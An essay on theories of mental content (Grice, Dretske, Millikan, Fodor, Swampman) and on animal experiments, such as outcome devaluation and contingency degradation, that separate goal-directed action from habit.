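Suppose engineers found a group of units in AlphaGo's network that became active whenever the program was ahead. The activity would carry information about who was winning, much as the rings in a tree stump carry information about the tree's age. But the rings are not beliefs about the tree's age, and the units might not represent winning either. To decide whether they do, we need to know what a state must do, besides correlate with something, to represent it.

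### Why information cannot be false

In 1957 the philosopher Paul Grice distinguished two kinds of meaning. Smoke means fire, and certain spots mean measles. Grice called this *natural meaning*, and it cannot be false. If Colleen's spots mean that she has measles, then she has measles. If she turns out to have an allergy instead, her spots did not mean measles. The sentence "Colleen has measles" has *non-natural meaning*. It means the same thing whether or not she has measles, so it can be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, which uses Colleen as an example, groups thoughts with sentences because a thought can also be meaningful and false.

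A looser correlation doesn't change this. Suppose that nine out of ten people with such spots have measles. The tenth person doesn't, but her spots are not mistaken. If a doctor concludes from them that she has measles, the mistake is in the doctor's belief.

A thermometer can give a wrong reading, but the standard that makes it wrong comes from the user, as with the thermostat's metal strip. The height of a mercury column can depend on air pressure as well as temperature. People could use the same tube to measure either, so a reading that is wrong for temperature might be right for pressure.

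### Adams's argument from content

Fred Adams's 2018 argument about plants and bacteria depends on this difference between information and meaning. It runs as follows:

1. Cognition requires states with conceptual content, which are about things outside the system and can be true or false of them.
2. States that only carry sensory information lack conceptual content.
3. So if sensory information alone drives a piece of behaviour, that behaviour is not cognitive.
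4. Sensory information alone drives the behaviour of plants and bacteria.
5. So the behaviour of plants and bacteria is not cognitive.

Sims reports an example that Adams uses to show what sensory information lacks. When a room warms up, the average kinetic energy of the air's molecules rises. A woman who senses the rise in temperature therefore also senses the rise in molecular energy, whether or not she is aware of it. But she can *think* that the room is getting warmer without thinking anything about molecules. Her sensory state carries information about both because it correlates with both, but in her thought she conceives of the change only as warming.

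Grice's distinction concerns whether a state can be false, and the warming room example concerns how finely a state distinguishes between descriptions of the same thing. A state might have one of these features without the other. For example, a simple animal could have a state that is sometimes false even though nothing in the animal distinguishes "food" from "fly". Adams's first premise requires both features, so someone who thinks the capacity for error is enough for cognition can accept everything he says about the warming room and still reject his argument. Sims takes a similar position, since he allows weaker sorts of content.

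The fourth premise is about particular organisms. According to Segundo-Ortin and Calvo, Adams compares a plant that folds its leaves when the temperature drops to a garage door that stops closing when a sensor detects something in the way. In both cases, detecting a condition causes a useful response, and Adams sees no more thought in the plant than in the door. He is also not persuaded that plants think by leaves that turn during the night towards the coming sunrise. He agrees that anticipation sounds like a cognitive capacity, but he thinks whether it is one depends on the mechanism, and that cognitive anticipation involves representations of the future.

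Segundo-Ortin and Calvo object that he has confused the anticipation, which needs explaining, with one way of explaining it. Some theories of cognition do without representations, and an argument that assumes those theories are wrong can't count against them. This is a fair complaint about the word "cognition", whose meaning is disputed, but like Sims's objection, it doesn't refute the narrower claim about belief.

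Calling a state conceptual does not explain how it came to have content. Adams says that the change from information to meaning involves a change in the format of the representation, and cites Fred Dretske's work as well as his own. We need an explanation of this kind before we can tell which states have meaning rather than just information.

### The frog and the pellet

A frog flicks out its tongue at almost anything small and dark that moves in front of it. In a pond this is usually an insect, but an experimenter can also get a frog to snap at pellets. The tongue is triggered by a state of the frog's visual system, *R*. It seems natural to say that *R* represents a fly, and that a frog snapping at a pellet has made a mistake.

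The simplest theory of content is that a state represents whatever causes it. Flies cause *R*, so *R* represents flies. But pellets also cause *R*, so *R* represents pellets too. Its content is then *fly or pellet*, which is true when a pellet goes by, so the frog has made no mistake. The theory would rule out human error in the same way, because whatever caused a mistaken belief would become part of what the belief was about. Philosophers call this the *disjunction problem*, a name that goes back to a 1984 paper by Jerry Fodor.

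The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes someone who glimpses crumpled paper blowing down a street and takes it for a cat. On the simplest theory, a thought represents whatever causes thoughts of its kind, so she would be correctly representing something that is either a cat or paper. The problem also arises when nobody is mistaken. If Mick's talk about his childhood dog makes Scott think about his own childhood cat, Scott's thought is about the cat, even though Mick's talk caused it.

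A related problem concerns distance. A fly affects the frog only through the light it reflects and the pattern this light makes on the frog's retina, and both of these also cause *R*. A theory of content should explain why *R* is about something in the pond and not about the frog's own eye. In *Disjunction and Distality*, Roche and Sober argue that a theory has to solve this problem and the disjunction problem together, a task they call "the hard problem".

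Counting only the causes that operate in normal conditions might rule out the paper in the street if the light was poor, but it wouldn't rule out the pellets, which the frog snaps at in perfect light. Fodor also asked why a state that means *cat* in good light should still mean *cat* in the dark, when cats and paper trigger it equally well. The more promising answers appeal to a state's function, or to the way some of its causes depend on others.

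### Dretske on learning

Dretske started with a strict notion of information, which he called *indication*. A state *R* indicates a condition *C* if, given the surrounding circumstances,

P(*C* | *R*) = 1.

In Dretske's example, a ringing doorbell indicates that somebody is at the door as long as only people ring doorbells. If people began making doorbells out of nuts, and squirrels started ringing them, a ring would no longer indicate that somebody was there.

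Indication can't be false, so Dretske added the idea of a function. Something whose function is to indicate *C* can fail to indicate it. On his account, roughly, *R* represents *C* if some process, such as learning, recruited *R* to cause a movement because *R* indicated *C*. Suppose a teacher trains a child to recognise dogs, using real dogs in good light and correcting her mistakes. By the end, some state in the child has acquired the function of indicating dogs. If a fox at dusk later triggers that state, the state still means *dog*, and the child is mistaken.

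Fodor replied that there is no clear moment at which learning stops and use begins. He added that a fox appearing at dusk on the last day of training would also have triggered the state. We could therefore say that the child had learned to recognise dogs or foxes, in which case her later response to the fox was correct. Answering that the teacher meant her to learn about dogs would assume what the theory was meant to explain, because the child's state would then get its content from the teacher's intention, which is itself about dogs.

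Dretske himself raised another difficulty. Some ocean bacteria need to avoid oxygen, and they contain tiny magnets that guide them down into oxygen-free sediment. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them up into oxygen-rich water, which kills them. This looks like a mistake if the magnets' function is to indicate where there is no oxygen, but if their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, they worked perfectly.

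In 1986 Dretske answered that a creature represents the more distant condition only if it can keep learning new ways to detect that condition. If its cues were fixed, we could always say that its state represented "this cue or that one". The bacteria have a single cue and can't learn others, so on this view they don't misrepresent anything. Barry Loewer objected that every creature stops learning when it dies, so its cues end up fixed too. More seriously, the requirement seems to rule out error in any sensory system that works without learning, and much of an animal's perception may be like that. Dretske later dropped learning as a condition for having content, but kept it for the sort of content that explains behaviour. So if the frog's snapping is innate, what *R* represents doesn't explain it.

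### Millikan on the users of a signal

Ruth Millikan looks at the system that uses a signal, which she calls the signal's *consumer*. When a beaver detects danger, it slaps the water with its tail and other beavers dive for cover. Diving benefits them only when there is danger, and the response has survived because splashes coincided with danger often enough. Millikan concludes that the splash represents danger, whatever made a particular beaver slap its tail. In *teleosemantics*, the same analysis applies to the alarm calls of vervet monkeys, which run into trees when they hear one call, look up when they hear another and look down when they hear a third. Each call is true when the response to it would help the monkeys survive, so the first is true when there is a leopard, the second when there is an eagle and the third when there is a snake.

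Producers and consumers can also be parts of a single animal. In the frog, the consumer of *R* is the system that catches prey. In the frog's ancestors, this system did something useful only when *R* occurred and there was food where the tongue landed. *R* therefore represents frog food, and a frog that snaps at a pellet is mistaken. On this account, *R* doesn't have to be reliable, provided it coincided with food often enough to be worth acting on.

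Millikan's account also seems to explain why *R* isn't about the retina, since retinal images didn't nourish the frog's ancestors. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, food also helped the frog only if light from it reached the eye, so the explanation may be incomplete. Another objection is that her account makes contents too specific. An infected fly would not have benefited the frog's ancestors, nor would a fly caught with a hungry crow nearby. By this reasoning, *R* would mean something like *healthy food with no crow nearby*.

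Paul Pietroski invented creatures called kimu to show how odd the results of Millikan's theory could be. The kimu were colour-blind until a mutation gave some of them a brain state that occurs in response to red. These kimu enjoy the state, so they climb the nearest hill each morning to see the sunrise. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. On Millikan's theory, the state represents the absence of snorf rather than red, and she accepts this consequence. Pietroski thinks the kimu's behaviour would count against her theory, because if someone planted a red flag among a crowd of snorf, the kimu would eagerly join them. The kimu might never have seen a snorf and might not recognise one.

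Karen Neander tied content to what a sensory system evolved to respond to. Evolution can't have selected the frog's visual system for responding to nutritional value, because the system has never been sensitive to it. On her account, *R* means roughly *something small, dark and moving*. A pellet fits that description, so a frog that snaps at one sees it correctly. *R* can still be false, as when frogs with a certain kind of brain damage try to catch an experimenter's hand or even their own limbs.

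Neander's account seems better suited to explaining what the frog can see, and Millikan's to explaining why frogs snap at all. But the two accounts conflict over the pellet, and further observation of the frog would not settle which is right. A biologist who reports that an organism "misrepresents" something is therefore relying on a theory of content as well as on what the organism did.

### Fodor on asymmetric dependence

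Fodor wanted an account that did not mention functions. He began with the thought that mistakes depend on getting things right. Foxes trigger someone's dog-recognising state only because she mistakes them for dogs. If dogs stopped triggering it, foxes would stop too. But if she got better at recognising foxes and they stopped triggering it, dogs still would. The link from foxes depends on the link from dogs and not the other way round, which Fodor calls *asymmetric dependence*. In outline, a state *X* means *dog* if three conditions hold:

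- It is a law that dogs cause *X*.
- If anything else causes *X*, its doing so depends asymmetrically on dogs' causing *X*.
- The dependence holds at a single time, so that breaking the link from dogs would break the others at once.

Fodor's last condition excludes cases like Pavlov's dogs, in which a later event depends on an earlier one. A bell makes a trained dog salivate only because food did so first, but salivating is not a thought about food.

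We can apply the test to the frog. If all the flies turned white, they would no longer trigger *R*, but small dark moving things still would. If frogs stopped responding to small dark moving things, flies as they are now would no longer trigger *R* either. The link from flies to *R* therefore depends on the link from small dark moving things, so Fodor's theory, like Neander's, implies that the frog's response to the pellet is not a mistake. But the same reasoning may also apply further inward, at the retina. If small dark things stopped producing their usual pattern on the retina, the pattern would still trigger *R*, which suggests that *R* is about the pattern.

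Adams himself, with Kenneth Aizawa, raised other objections in 1994. An electrode in the right place could trigger the dog-recognising state directly, and its ability to do so wouldn't depend on dogs. It is also unclear why a fox's power to affect someone's neurons should depend on a dog's. The obvious explanation is that the state means *dog* and foxes remind the person of dogs, but this is circular, because Fodor needed the dependence to explain what the state means.

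None of these theories has won general agreement. In a comment on *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, the philosopher Frances Egan says that no existing account based on information or function picks out content as fine-grained and determinate as we take mental content to be. This is awkward for Adams, who holds that cognition requires fine-grained content. His claim about plants therefore can't rest on a finished theory that biologists could apply to plants and people alike. Egan's point doesn't show that people lack such content, since a person can tell us that she was thinking about the warmth and has never heard of molecular energy.

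### Swampman

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined standing in a swamp when lightning strikes a dead tree nearby. The lightning destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him. The replica walks out of the swamp, appears to recognise Davidson's friends, goes to his house and seems to write philosophy there. In Davidson's view, the replica, which he called Swampman, would have no thoughts. It couldn't recognise his friends because it had never met them, and it couldn't mean what he meant by "house" because it had not learned the word by encountering houses.

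Other philosophers found this so implausible that they turned the story into an objection. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* expresses their reaction by adapting a question from Shakespeare's Shylock, asking whether Swampman would laugh if somebody tickled him. Millikan, Dretske and Neander all make content depend on a history of selection or learning. Swampman has no such history, so on their theories nothing in his head is about anything a minute after the lightning. Fodor's theory avoids this result because it makes content depend on laws that hold now. By Dennett's standard, Swampman would be a believer as soon as we could predict his behaviour by treating him as one.

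Millikan replies that her theory describes what beliefs are in the creatures that actually have them, not everything our word "belief" might seem to cover, so an imaginary accident like Swampman can't refute it. We can recognise water without being experts on its nature, and a liquid that looked and tasted like water would not be water if its chemistry were different. Similarly, if beliefs turn out to be states with a certain kind of history, then Swampman has only convincing imitations of them, however real they seem to us.

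This reply is reasonable, but the difficulty also arises without lightning. Suppose that a mutation gives one rabbit neurons that fire when a dog is near and make it freeze. The neurons help the rabbit survive, and after many generations most rabbits have them. On Millikan's account, the later rabbits' neurons represent danger, while the first rabbit's represent nothing, although they do exactly the same thing. Many people will accept this about a rabbit's reflex more readily than about a man who seems to be talking to his friends. But anyone who accepts it has to give up the idea that examining a system as it is now can always show whether its states represent anything.

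### Asking for more than the capacity for error

On Millikan's theory, quite simple organisms can have states that are false. Other philosophers have proposed stricter criteria for representation, partly to exclude such organisms.

A paramecium is a single-celled organism that moves in response to light. Fodor's 1986 paper "Why Paramecia Don't Have Mental Representations" compares the properties a paramecium can respond to with those a person can. There are laws of nature about the intensity of light, so a mechanism can respond to it simply by obeying those laws. There are no laws about crumpled shirts, yet a person can pick one out of a pile of laundry. Fodor argued that the person must infer that it is a crumpled shirt from properties that do fall under laws, such as the pattern of light reaching the eyes, and that this inference requires representations. Paramecia respond only to properties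 that fall under laws, so we have no reason to suppose that they have representations.

This mark excludes the thermostat, and it excludes the frog if the frog is responding only to size, darkness and movement. It might admit the dog that goes to the door when its owner's car arrives, since no law of nature is about the owner's car. But the dog may be responding to a particular engine note, and properties of sound do figure in laws. To find out, we would have to vary the cues, as Bennett proposed for the animal with an alarm cry. Fodor's mark also depends on a clear division between properties that figure in laws and properties that don't. Someone who thinks that biology has laws about predators and prey will divide them differently.

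Tyler Burge's *Origins of Objectivity* (2010) distinguishes perception from merely registering a stimulus, and the main evidence he looks for is *perceptual constancy*. A plate looks round even at an angle, when its image on the retina is oval, and it looks white in both sunlight and shade, though the light reaching the eye is very different. Because the perceptual state tracks the plate rather than the stimulation, it can be right or wrong about the plate. Constancy also helps with the problem of distance, because there is no single retinal pattern for the state to be about, although Dretske saw that a critic could propose a long list of patterns instead.

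Sims reports the speculative conclusion that Burge's criteria admit animals as far from us as spiders. A frog would qualify if it could judge the real size of an insect at different distances. Burge also separates accuracy from usefulness, while Millikan ties them together. A rabbit that took every passing shadow for a hawk would often be wrong, but might live longer as a result. Burge's distinction fits how we ordinarily think about truth, but it doesn't turn perception into belief. Burge doesn't require perceivers to have concepts, so an animal could meet his standard and still fail Adams's.

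Kim Sterelny's *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003) considers how animals use their internal states. When a puff of air makes a cockroach turn and run, the state this produces in the cockroach has only one use. Sterelny contrasts such detection with *decoupled* representations, which track a feature of the world without being tied to any one response. An animal with a decoupled representation of where a leopard is might hide now, warn its young, or take another path to the water tomorrow. Between these extremes are animals that use several cues to track something but always respond to it in the same way.

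The frog's state fails this test if it leads only to snapping, and so does the beaver's splash if the other beavers can only respond by diving. Both count as representations for Millikan. Sterelny's mark is useful because an observer can check whether different kinds of behaviour use the same information. It is also the closest of the three to the ordinary idea of belief, since the woman who believes that her room is cold can fetch a blanket as well as turn up the heating. But decoupling doesn't guarantee the fine-grained content that Adams wants. An animal could use what it knows about a leopard in a dozen ways without distinguishing leopards from other large spotted animals.

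### What cognitive scientists study

Adams defends his first premise by appealing to cognitive science. He thinks biologists who attribute cognition to plants are talking about something else, because cognitive scientists use the word for processes that involve conceptual content. He doesn't mind if the biologists are only using a convenient figure of speech, but he thinks it does harm if they mean it literally.

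Sims replies that much of cognitive science doesn't fit this description, because its explanations don't essentially involve concepts. Some researchers study blindsight, in which people with damage to the visual areas of the brain respond accurately to things they say they can't see. Others study the separate pathways the brain uses for recognising objects and for guiding movement, or explain how movement develops through the interaction of brain, body and surroundings. The outfielder's way of catching a ball is a standard example from this research.

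Adams could say that "cognitive science" is a misleading name for a field that studies some cognition and much else. Sims has anticipated this answer. If the field studies both, its practice can't show that cognition is limited to conceptual thought. Adams would need another way to identify the part that studies cognition, and using his own criterion would be circular. Adams's position is harder to defend because he complains in his letter to Inference that cognitive science still has no agreed understanding of what makes a process cognitive. If he is right, the biologists haven't departed from any settled usage.

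A defender of Adams can begin by distinguishing whether a process is worth studying from whether it is cognition. Colaço (2022) argues for this distinction in *Why studying plant cognition is valuable, even if plants aren’t cognitive*. Similarly, blindsight and ball-catching could be good subjects for cognitive scientists even if some of the processes involved are not cognition.

The defender also needs an independent criterion, and Adams's earlier work with Garrison supplies one by tying cognition to actions that a system performs for reasons. The outfielder runs because she wants to catch the ball and believes that she can. The link between her eyes and her legs involves no concepts, but cognitive scientists study it because it helps her do something she has a reason to do. Similarly, physiologists study saliva because it contributes to digestion, but they don't treat wetness itself as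 digestion. On this view, the same link between sensing and moving would not be cognitive in an organism that did nothing for reasons.

This answers the charge of circularity, but it means Adams can no longer say that biologists are misusing a word whose meaning cognitive scientists have fixed. He has to argue instead that acting for reasons marks a division in nature important enough to deserve the word. Biologists who think that a bacterium and a person differ only in degree will not accept that.

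## Testing whether behaviour depends on a belief and a desire

A hungry rat presses a lever repeatedly, and each press delivers a food pellet. The rat may be pressing because it wants pellets and believes that the lever delivers them. Or each pellet may have strengthened a link between seeing the lever and pressing it, so that the rat now presses whenever it sees the lever. In that case, past pellets explain why the rat presses, but it isn't pressing to get more. The rat would press steadily either way, so counting presses can't show which explanation is right.

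The psychologists Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, defend a way of deciding that they had proposed five years earlier. They hold that we should explain an animal's action by intentional states only if experiments show that it depends on two of them:

- a belief that the action causes some outcome, which they call an instrumental belief;
- a desire for that outcome.

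The belief and the desire must also combine rationally, so that the action makes sense given what is believed and desired. This is close to Davidson's account of acting for a reason, but it also requires evidence that these conditions are met.

Nobody can observe the rat's belief or desire directly. As Bennett points out, behaviour shows what an animal wants only if we know what it thinks, and vice versa. A rat that stops pressing may no longer want pellets, or it may think the lever no longer works. Experimenters therefore try to change the belief or the desire while leaving the other alone. If the rat presses because of both, changing either one should change how much it presses. This test works with a single lever, whereas Bennett's unity condition needs an animal that gets food in many ways.

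### Calculated values and stored values

To see what the experiments look for, suppose a rat can press a lever for pellets or pull a chain for sugar water. Each action produces its reward with a probability of 0.2, and each reward is worth 10 units to the rat.

One way to value the lever is to keep two records, one of how likely pressing is to produce a pellet and one of how much a pellet is worth, and to multiply them when deciding what to do. This gives 0.2 × 10 = 2. The first record functions as a belief and the second as a desire. Researchers call this *model-based* control, because the animal relies on a model of what its actions lead to.

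The alternative is *model-free* control, which Smith and Graybiel (2014), in *Investigating habits*, describe as storing value on the basis of experience. A model-free rat has one number for each action and adjusts it after every attempt. A simple rule is

new value = old value + 0.1 × (reward received − old value),

where the reward received is 10 if the action pays and 0 if it doesn't. After many attempts, the stored value hovers around 2, the average payment. At this stage the two methods agree, and both rats would use the lever and the chain equally.

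Now suppose the experimenter takes the rat away from the lever and makes pellets worthless to it.

| Method | Lever (pellets) | Chain (sugar water) |
|---|---|---|
| Either method, before the change | 2 | 2 |
| Calculated from belief and desire, after the change | 0.2 × 0 = 0 | 0.2 × 10 = 2 |
| Stored value, after the change | 2 | 2 |

The model-based rat should stop using the lever at once. The model-free rat should keep using both, because its number for the lever reflects how rewarding past presses were but doesn't identify the reward. That number will change only if the rat presses the lever and gets a pellet it no longer wants.

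The experimenter therefore has to run the final test without rewards. If the pellets kept coming, the model-free rat would count each press as worth 0. After ten presses, its value for the lever would fall to about 0.7, while its value for the chain would still average about 2. It would then come to prefer the chain, as the model-based rat does, and the experimenter couldn't tell the two apart. Without rewards, the stored values of the two actions start equal and fall in the same way, so any immediate preference for the chain must come from something other than those values.

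### Devaluing the reward

Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson developed the standard form of this experiment. Hungry rats first learn to press a lever for pellets. Then, away from the lever, the experimenters devalue the pellets, usually by letting the rats eat some and then injecting them with lithium chloride, which causes nausea. Finally, the experimenters return the rats to the lever, which no longer delivers anything, and count how often the rats press it.

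*Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) describes a design in which a second group of rats receives the same pellets and the same injections, but on different days. These rats have also been ill and have also eaten pellets away from the lever, but they have no reason to connect the two. If illness only made rats sluggish, both groups would press the lever less. After moderate training, the rats that have learned to dislike the pellets press less than the others.

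This is strong evidence against a bare link between lever and movement. Pressing the lever had never brought the rats a pellet that disgusted them. To press less, they had to combine what they had learned at the lever, that pressing brings pellets, with what they had learned elsewhere, that pellets are now unpleasant.

The test still leaves room for a simpler explanation. The box might remind the rat of pellets and make it feel queasy, and a queasy rat might do less of everything. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes a version of the test that addresses this. The rat learns to press a lever for one reward and pull a chain for another, such as pellets and sucrose solution, and then eats its fill of one of them. Afterwards it avoids only the response that earned that reward. General reluctance can't explain this, because the rat makes both responses in the same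 box and is equally full for each. A critic could still say that the lever itself has become disgusting. An experimenter could answer by using a single rod that the rat pushes left for pellets and right for sucrose, so that both rewards are associated with the same object.

If the rat pressed less because the lever disgusted it, it would resemble Davidson's climber, whose fear loosened his grip. Its attitude to pellets would affect its pressing without giving it a reason to press less. The extra controls are therefore needed for philosophical as well as practical reasons.

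### Changing what the action causes

Devaluation changes the supposed desire. To test the supposed belief, experimenters leave the reward as attractive as before and change what the action does. They measure the connection between action and outcome as a difference between two probabilities:

Δ*P* = P(outcome | action) − P(outcome | no action).

In the invented example, pressing produces a pellet with a probability of 0.2 and not pressing produces nothing, so Δ*P* is 0.2. In a procedure called *contingency degradation*, the experimenter starts giving free pellets with a probability of 0.2 whenever the rat isn't pressing, which reduces Δ*P* to 0. Pellets still follow presses as often as before, so a link strengthened by pellets should survive. But a rat that presses because it believes pressing makes a difference should stop once it finds that pressing no longer does.

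Free food could also reduce pressing by filling the rat up or keeping it busy at the tray. *Controlling one's world* describes experiments with marmosets that addressed this problem. The monkeys learned two actions, each of which earned a different juice. In some sessions the experimenters also gave them the juice they were earning for free, and in others the other juice. Both arrangements supplied extra juice, but only the first made the action pointless, and the monkeys responded less under it. They may also have tired of a juice they were getting from two sources, so it would help to measure how much of it they would still drink.

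An *omission schedule* goes further and makes the action prevent the reward. If a pellet arrives with a probability of 0.2 unless the rat presses, Δ*P* is −0.2. Rats may press less under this arrangement just because pressing no longer produces pellets. To test whether they also learn that pressing prevents pellets, Exton-McGuinness, Patton and colleagues (2014), in *Reconsolidation of a well-learned instrumental memory*, gave other rats pellets on a matched schedule, whatever those rats did. Over seven days, undrugged rats on the omission schedule pressed less than the matched rats. They seem to have learned that pressing prevented pellets, although each group had only four rats.

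Omission schedules are most informative when an animal approaches something that signals food, because the signal may simply draw the animal towards it, even though approaching food looks like the plainest case of acting on a desire. Wayne Hershberger tested this with chicks, using a food bowl that moved away when they walked towards it and came nearer when they walked away. The chicks kept approaching it and obtained food about 30% of the time. Heyes and Dickinson took persistence on such schedules as evidence that the behaviour doesn't depend on a belief that approaching brings food.

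The philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff disagreed. They argued that a 30% success rate, though far from the best the chicks could have done, might be enough to sustain the belief that approaching works, since people keep up many practices that succeed less often.

Heyes and Dickinson replied by describing how a pigeon's behaviour changed over time. The pigeon had learned that a small visual stimulus signalled food, and it pecked at the stimulus whenever it appeared. The experimenters then cancelled the food on any trial in which the bird pecked. At first it pecked every time and got nothing, but after a while it stopped. The food then returned, and the bird began pecking again. It went through this cycle twice in 40 trials, and Heyes and Dickinson report that such cycles often continue indefinitely.

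If the pigeon pecked because it believed that pecking produced food, pecking without getting food should have weakened the belief, and may have done so. But the next stage should not have restored the belief, since food came only when the bird didn't peck. A simpler account fits both stages. While the bird pecks, food no longer follows the stimulus, so the stimulus loses its attraction. When the bird stops pecking, food follows the stimulus again and the attraction returns.

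This is a good answer to the suggestion that the bird had failed to notice that holding back works better, because holding back is what set it pecking again. It is a less complete answer about the chicks, because it relies on their behaviour having followed the same pattern, and an average of 30% is compatible with other patterns. Allen and Bekoff's proposal should also predict that a chick approaches more often after an approach succeeds, whereas the simpler account predicts that it approaches more often after a retreat succeeds. A record of each chick's successive attempts could distinguish the two accounts.

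A rat could pass contingency tests without any record of which action produces which reward, a limitation that the devaluation test avoids. A model-free rat might store one value for pressing and another for waiting. Waiting comes to bring as much reward as pressing under contingency degradation, and more under omission. In both cases the rat would gradually press less just by comparing the two values. But devaluation alone doesn't show that the rat distinguishes what pressing causes from what merely tends to accompany it. An experimenter therefore needs both kinds of test to get evidence of both the belief and the desire.

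### Thirsty rats that had to learn what to want

Dickinson and Dawson's experiments in the late 1980s show how easily an experimenter can misjudge an animal's desires. Hungry rats learned to do something that gave them access to sucrose solution, and the experimenters then made them thirsty instead. A thirsty rat should presumably want a sweet liquid more than a dry pellet, so the change should have affected the rats' behaviour if that behaviour served their desires.

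Thirst affected what the rats did only if they had previously consumed both the sucrose solution and the food pellets while thirsty. An experimenter who had tested only rats without that experience would have wrongly concluded that desire played no part in their behaviour.

What the experienced rats had acquired is usually called *incentive learning*. A rat apparently has to drink sucrose solution while thirsty, and find it good, to learn that it is worth working for when thirsty. In terms of the invented example, a change in the rat's bodily needs doesn't update its record of what a reward is worth without some experience of the reward.

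*preference aversion*, a set of lecture slides by Stephen Butterfill, uses research of this kind to separate hunger from desire. A rat might have either one for a food without the other. The slides treat visits to the food tray as a measure of hunger, because the learned signals in the box can draw the rat to the tray directly. They treat lever presses as a measure of desire, because pressing depends mainly on the value the rat has learned to place on the outcome. The two measures can therefore give different results for the same rat in the same session.

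This makes the second criterion harder to apply. Philosophers since Davidson have usually treated everything that moves an agent towards a goal as one pro attitude, with beliefs determining how the agent acts on it. If Butterfill is right, a single piece of behaviour can depend on several motivational states, which may conflict. Before concluding that an animal does or doesn't want something, a researcher has to know which of its activities depend on which state. The slides raise the question of why we should assume that pressing reveals one state and visits to the tray reveal the other.

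### How an action becomes a habit

Adams later found that the result of the devaluation test depends on how much training a rat has had. When he kept training rats long after they had learned to press the lever, and then made them averse to the pellets, they still pressed it. According to Bouton, such a rat will work for food that it would reject if someone offered it. Researchers call this behaviour a *habit*. A person who flicks the light switch during a power cut, knowing it won't work, is probably also acting out of habit.

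The two criteria therefore apply to a particular action at a particular time, not to the animal as a whole. A rat might press a lever in its first week because it wants pellets and in its fourth week from habit, and the pressing could look the same both times.

Besides the amount of practice, the reward schedule affects how soon habits form. They form sooner when rewards become available at unpredictable intervals of time than when rewards depend on the number of presses. On an interval schedule, pressing faster gains the rat very little, so it has less experience of its pressing making a difference. *Maintained goal-directed control with overtraining on ratio schedules* (Garr, Padovan-Hernandez and colleagues, 2021) reports that rats whose rewards depended on the number of presses remained sensitive to the value of the outcome despite heavy training, and that their sensitivity seemed if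 anything to grow.

Bouton and his colleagues found that whether a habit forms can also depend on how predictable the reward is. They rewarded rats for pressing only while a 30-second tone was playing. After 66 sessions, in which presses had produced roughly 1,054 pellets, the rats still pressed less once they disliked the pellets. Without the tone, about 360 pellets can be enough to create a habit. On the original schedule, a rat earned a pellet in only about half of the tones. When the experimenters arranged for it to earn one in every tone, a habit formed. Bouton suggests that animals stop paying attention to what they are doing when the result is no longer in doubt. The idea is plausible, but it doesn't explain what happened when the signal to begin was the lever itself sliding into the box. In that case, habits formed whether or not the reward was certain.

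Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026) combined several of these procedures in *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*. They trained 27 mice to press a lever for a chocolate or vanilla nutritional drink. Some mice spent two days on the final training schedule and others seven. Before each test, a mouse could drink freely for 45 minutes. On one day it had the flavour it had been earning and on the other day the other flavour, so it was full both times but tired of its own reward only once. In the ten-minute tests, pressing the lever earned nothing. Mice with two days' training pressed less after drinking their own flavour than after drinking the other. Those with seven days' training showed no reliable difference.

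The experimenters then gave the drink automatically every 20 seconds, but each press restarted the count. The mice with more training pressed more, so they got less to drink. When the experimenters used a drug to suppress activity in the dorsolateral striatum, a brain region that earlier studies had linked to habit, the overtrained mice became sensitive again to both the value of the drink and the delay caused by pressing.

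That last result suggests that these mice still knew what pressing did, but that the habit kept this knowledge from controlling their behaviour. Other evidence supports this. Exton-McGuinness and colleagues trained rats until devaluing the pellets had no effect on their pressing. After a single session on a different reward schedule, similar rats pressed less for devalued pellets. Bouton reports that an unexpected reward or a change of surroundings can also make behaviour goal-directed again. So when an animal fails the devaluation test, we can conclude that its desire isn't controlling the behaviour in that situation, but not that it lacks the relevant belief.

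### Five attempts to give people habits

People form habits, so heavy practice should make them fail the devaluation test too, and in 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported that it did. Their participants pressed keys to get two kinds of snack, then ate their fill of one. Those trained for three days kept pressing for that snack more than those trained for one day.

de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, report five attempts to produce such an effect, all of which failed. In the first, 74 students learned to press a foot pedal to prevent an electric shock to one wrist or the other. Some had two trials with each warning signal and others had 33. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist, so that the signal for that side no longer mattered. On average, the students reduced their responses to the harmless signal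 by 74% and to the other by 2%. The extra practice did not make them reliably worse at telling the two apart.

The second experiment replaced the shocks with unpleasant noises and gave 72 people 4, 48 or 96 trials with each signal. Responses to the harmless signal fell by 79%, and the group with the most training did about as well as the group with the least. In the third experiment, people earned imaginary coins, some of which then lost their value in a "stock market crash". They had to respond quickly, which should have favoured habits, but associations they had practised 160 times caused no more errors than those they had practised 32 times. The last two experiments repeated Tricomi's procedure and did not reproduce her result.

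The participants probably did have habits, but the test may detect only habits strong enough to overcome an instruction they have just heard. The experimenters told people which wrist was safe, or which coins had lost their value, and a few dozen trials is very little practice compared with years of using a light switch. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder do worse on some of these tasks. Many researchers had attributed this to unusually strong habits, but de Wit and colleagues think it fits better with weak control by goals. The test alone can't separate the two explanations, because either would make a person respond to the harmless signal.

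### When failing the test is misleading

The thirsty rats failed because the experimenters had misjudged what the rats wanted. A test can also mislead because the devaluation hasn't worked. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* discusses a study in which smokers had a cigarette before a test of whether they would still work for tobacco. They wanted cigarettes less than before, but still chose to work for them more than 40% of the time. Smokers know they will want another cigarette soon, so cigarettes may have kept much of their value. If so, an experimenter who assumed they were now worth nothing to the smokers would have mistaken a sensible choice for a habit.

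*Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* (Iguchi, Lin and colleagues, 2017) reports a more complicated effect of training than Adams had found. After eating their fill of the reward, rats trained for 2, 8 or 31 sessions pressed the lever as much as ever, while those trained for 16 pressed less, as they should if they were pressing for the food. The rats with 31 sessions had presumably formed a habit, but those with 2 had hardly had time to. When the experimenters added a second lever that had never produced anything, the rats with 2 sessions pressed both without a clear preference, while those with 31 kept almost entirely to the one they knew. Iguchi and colleagues suggest that the rats with 2 sessions were exploring.

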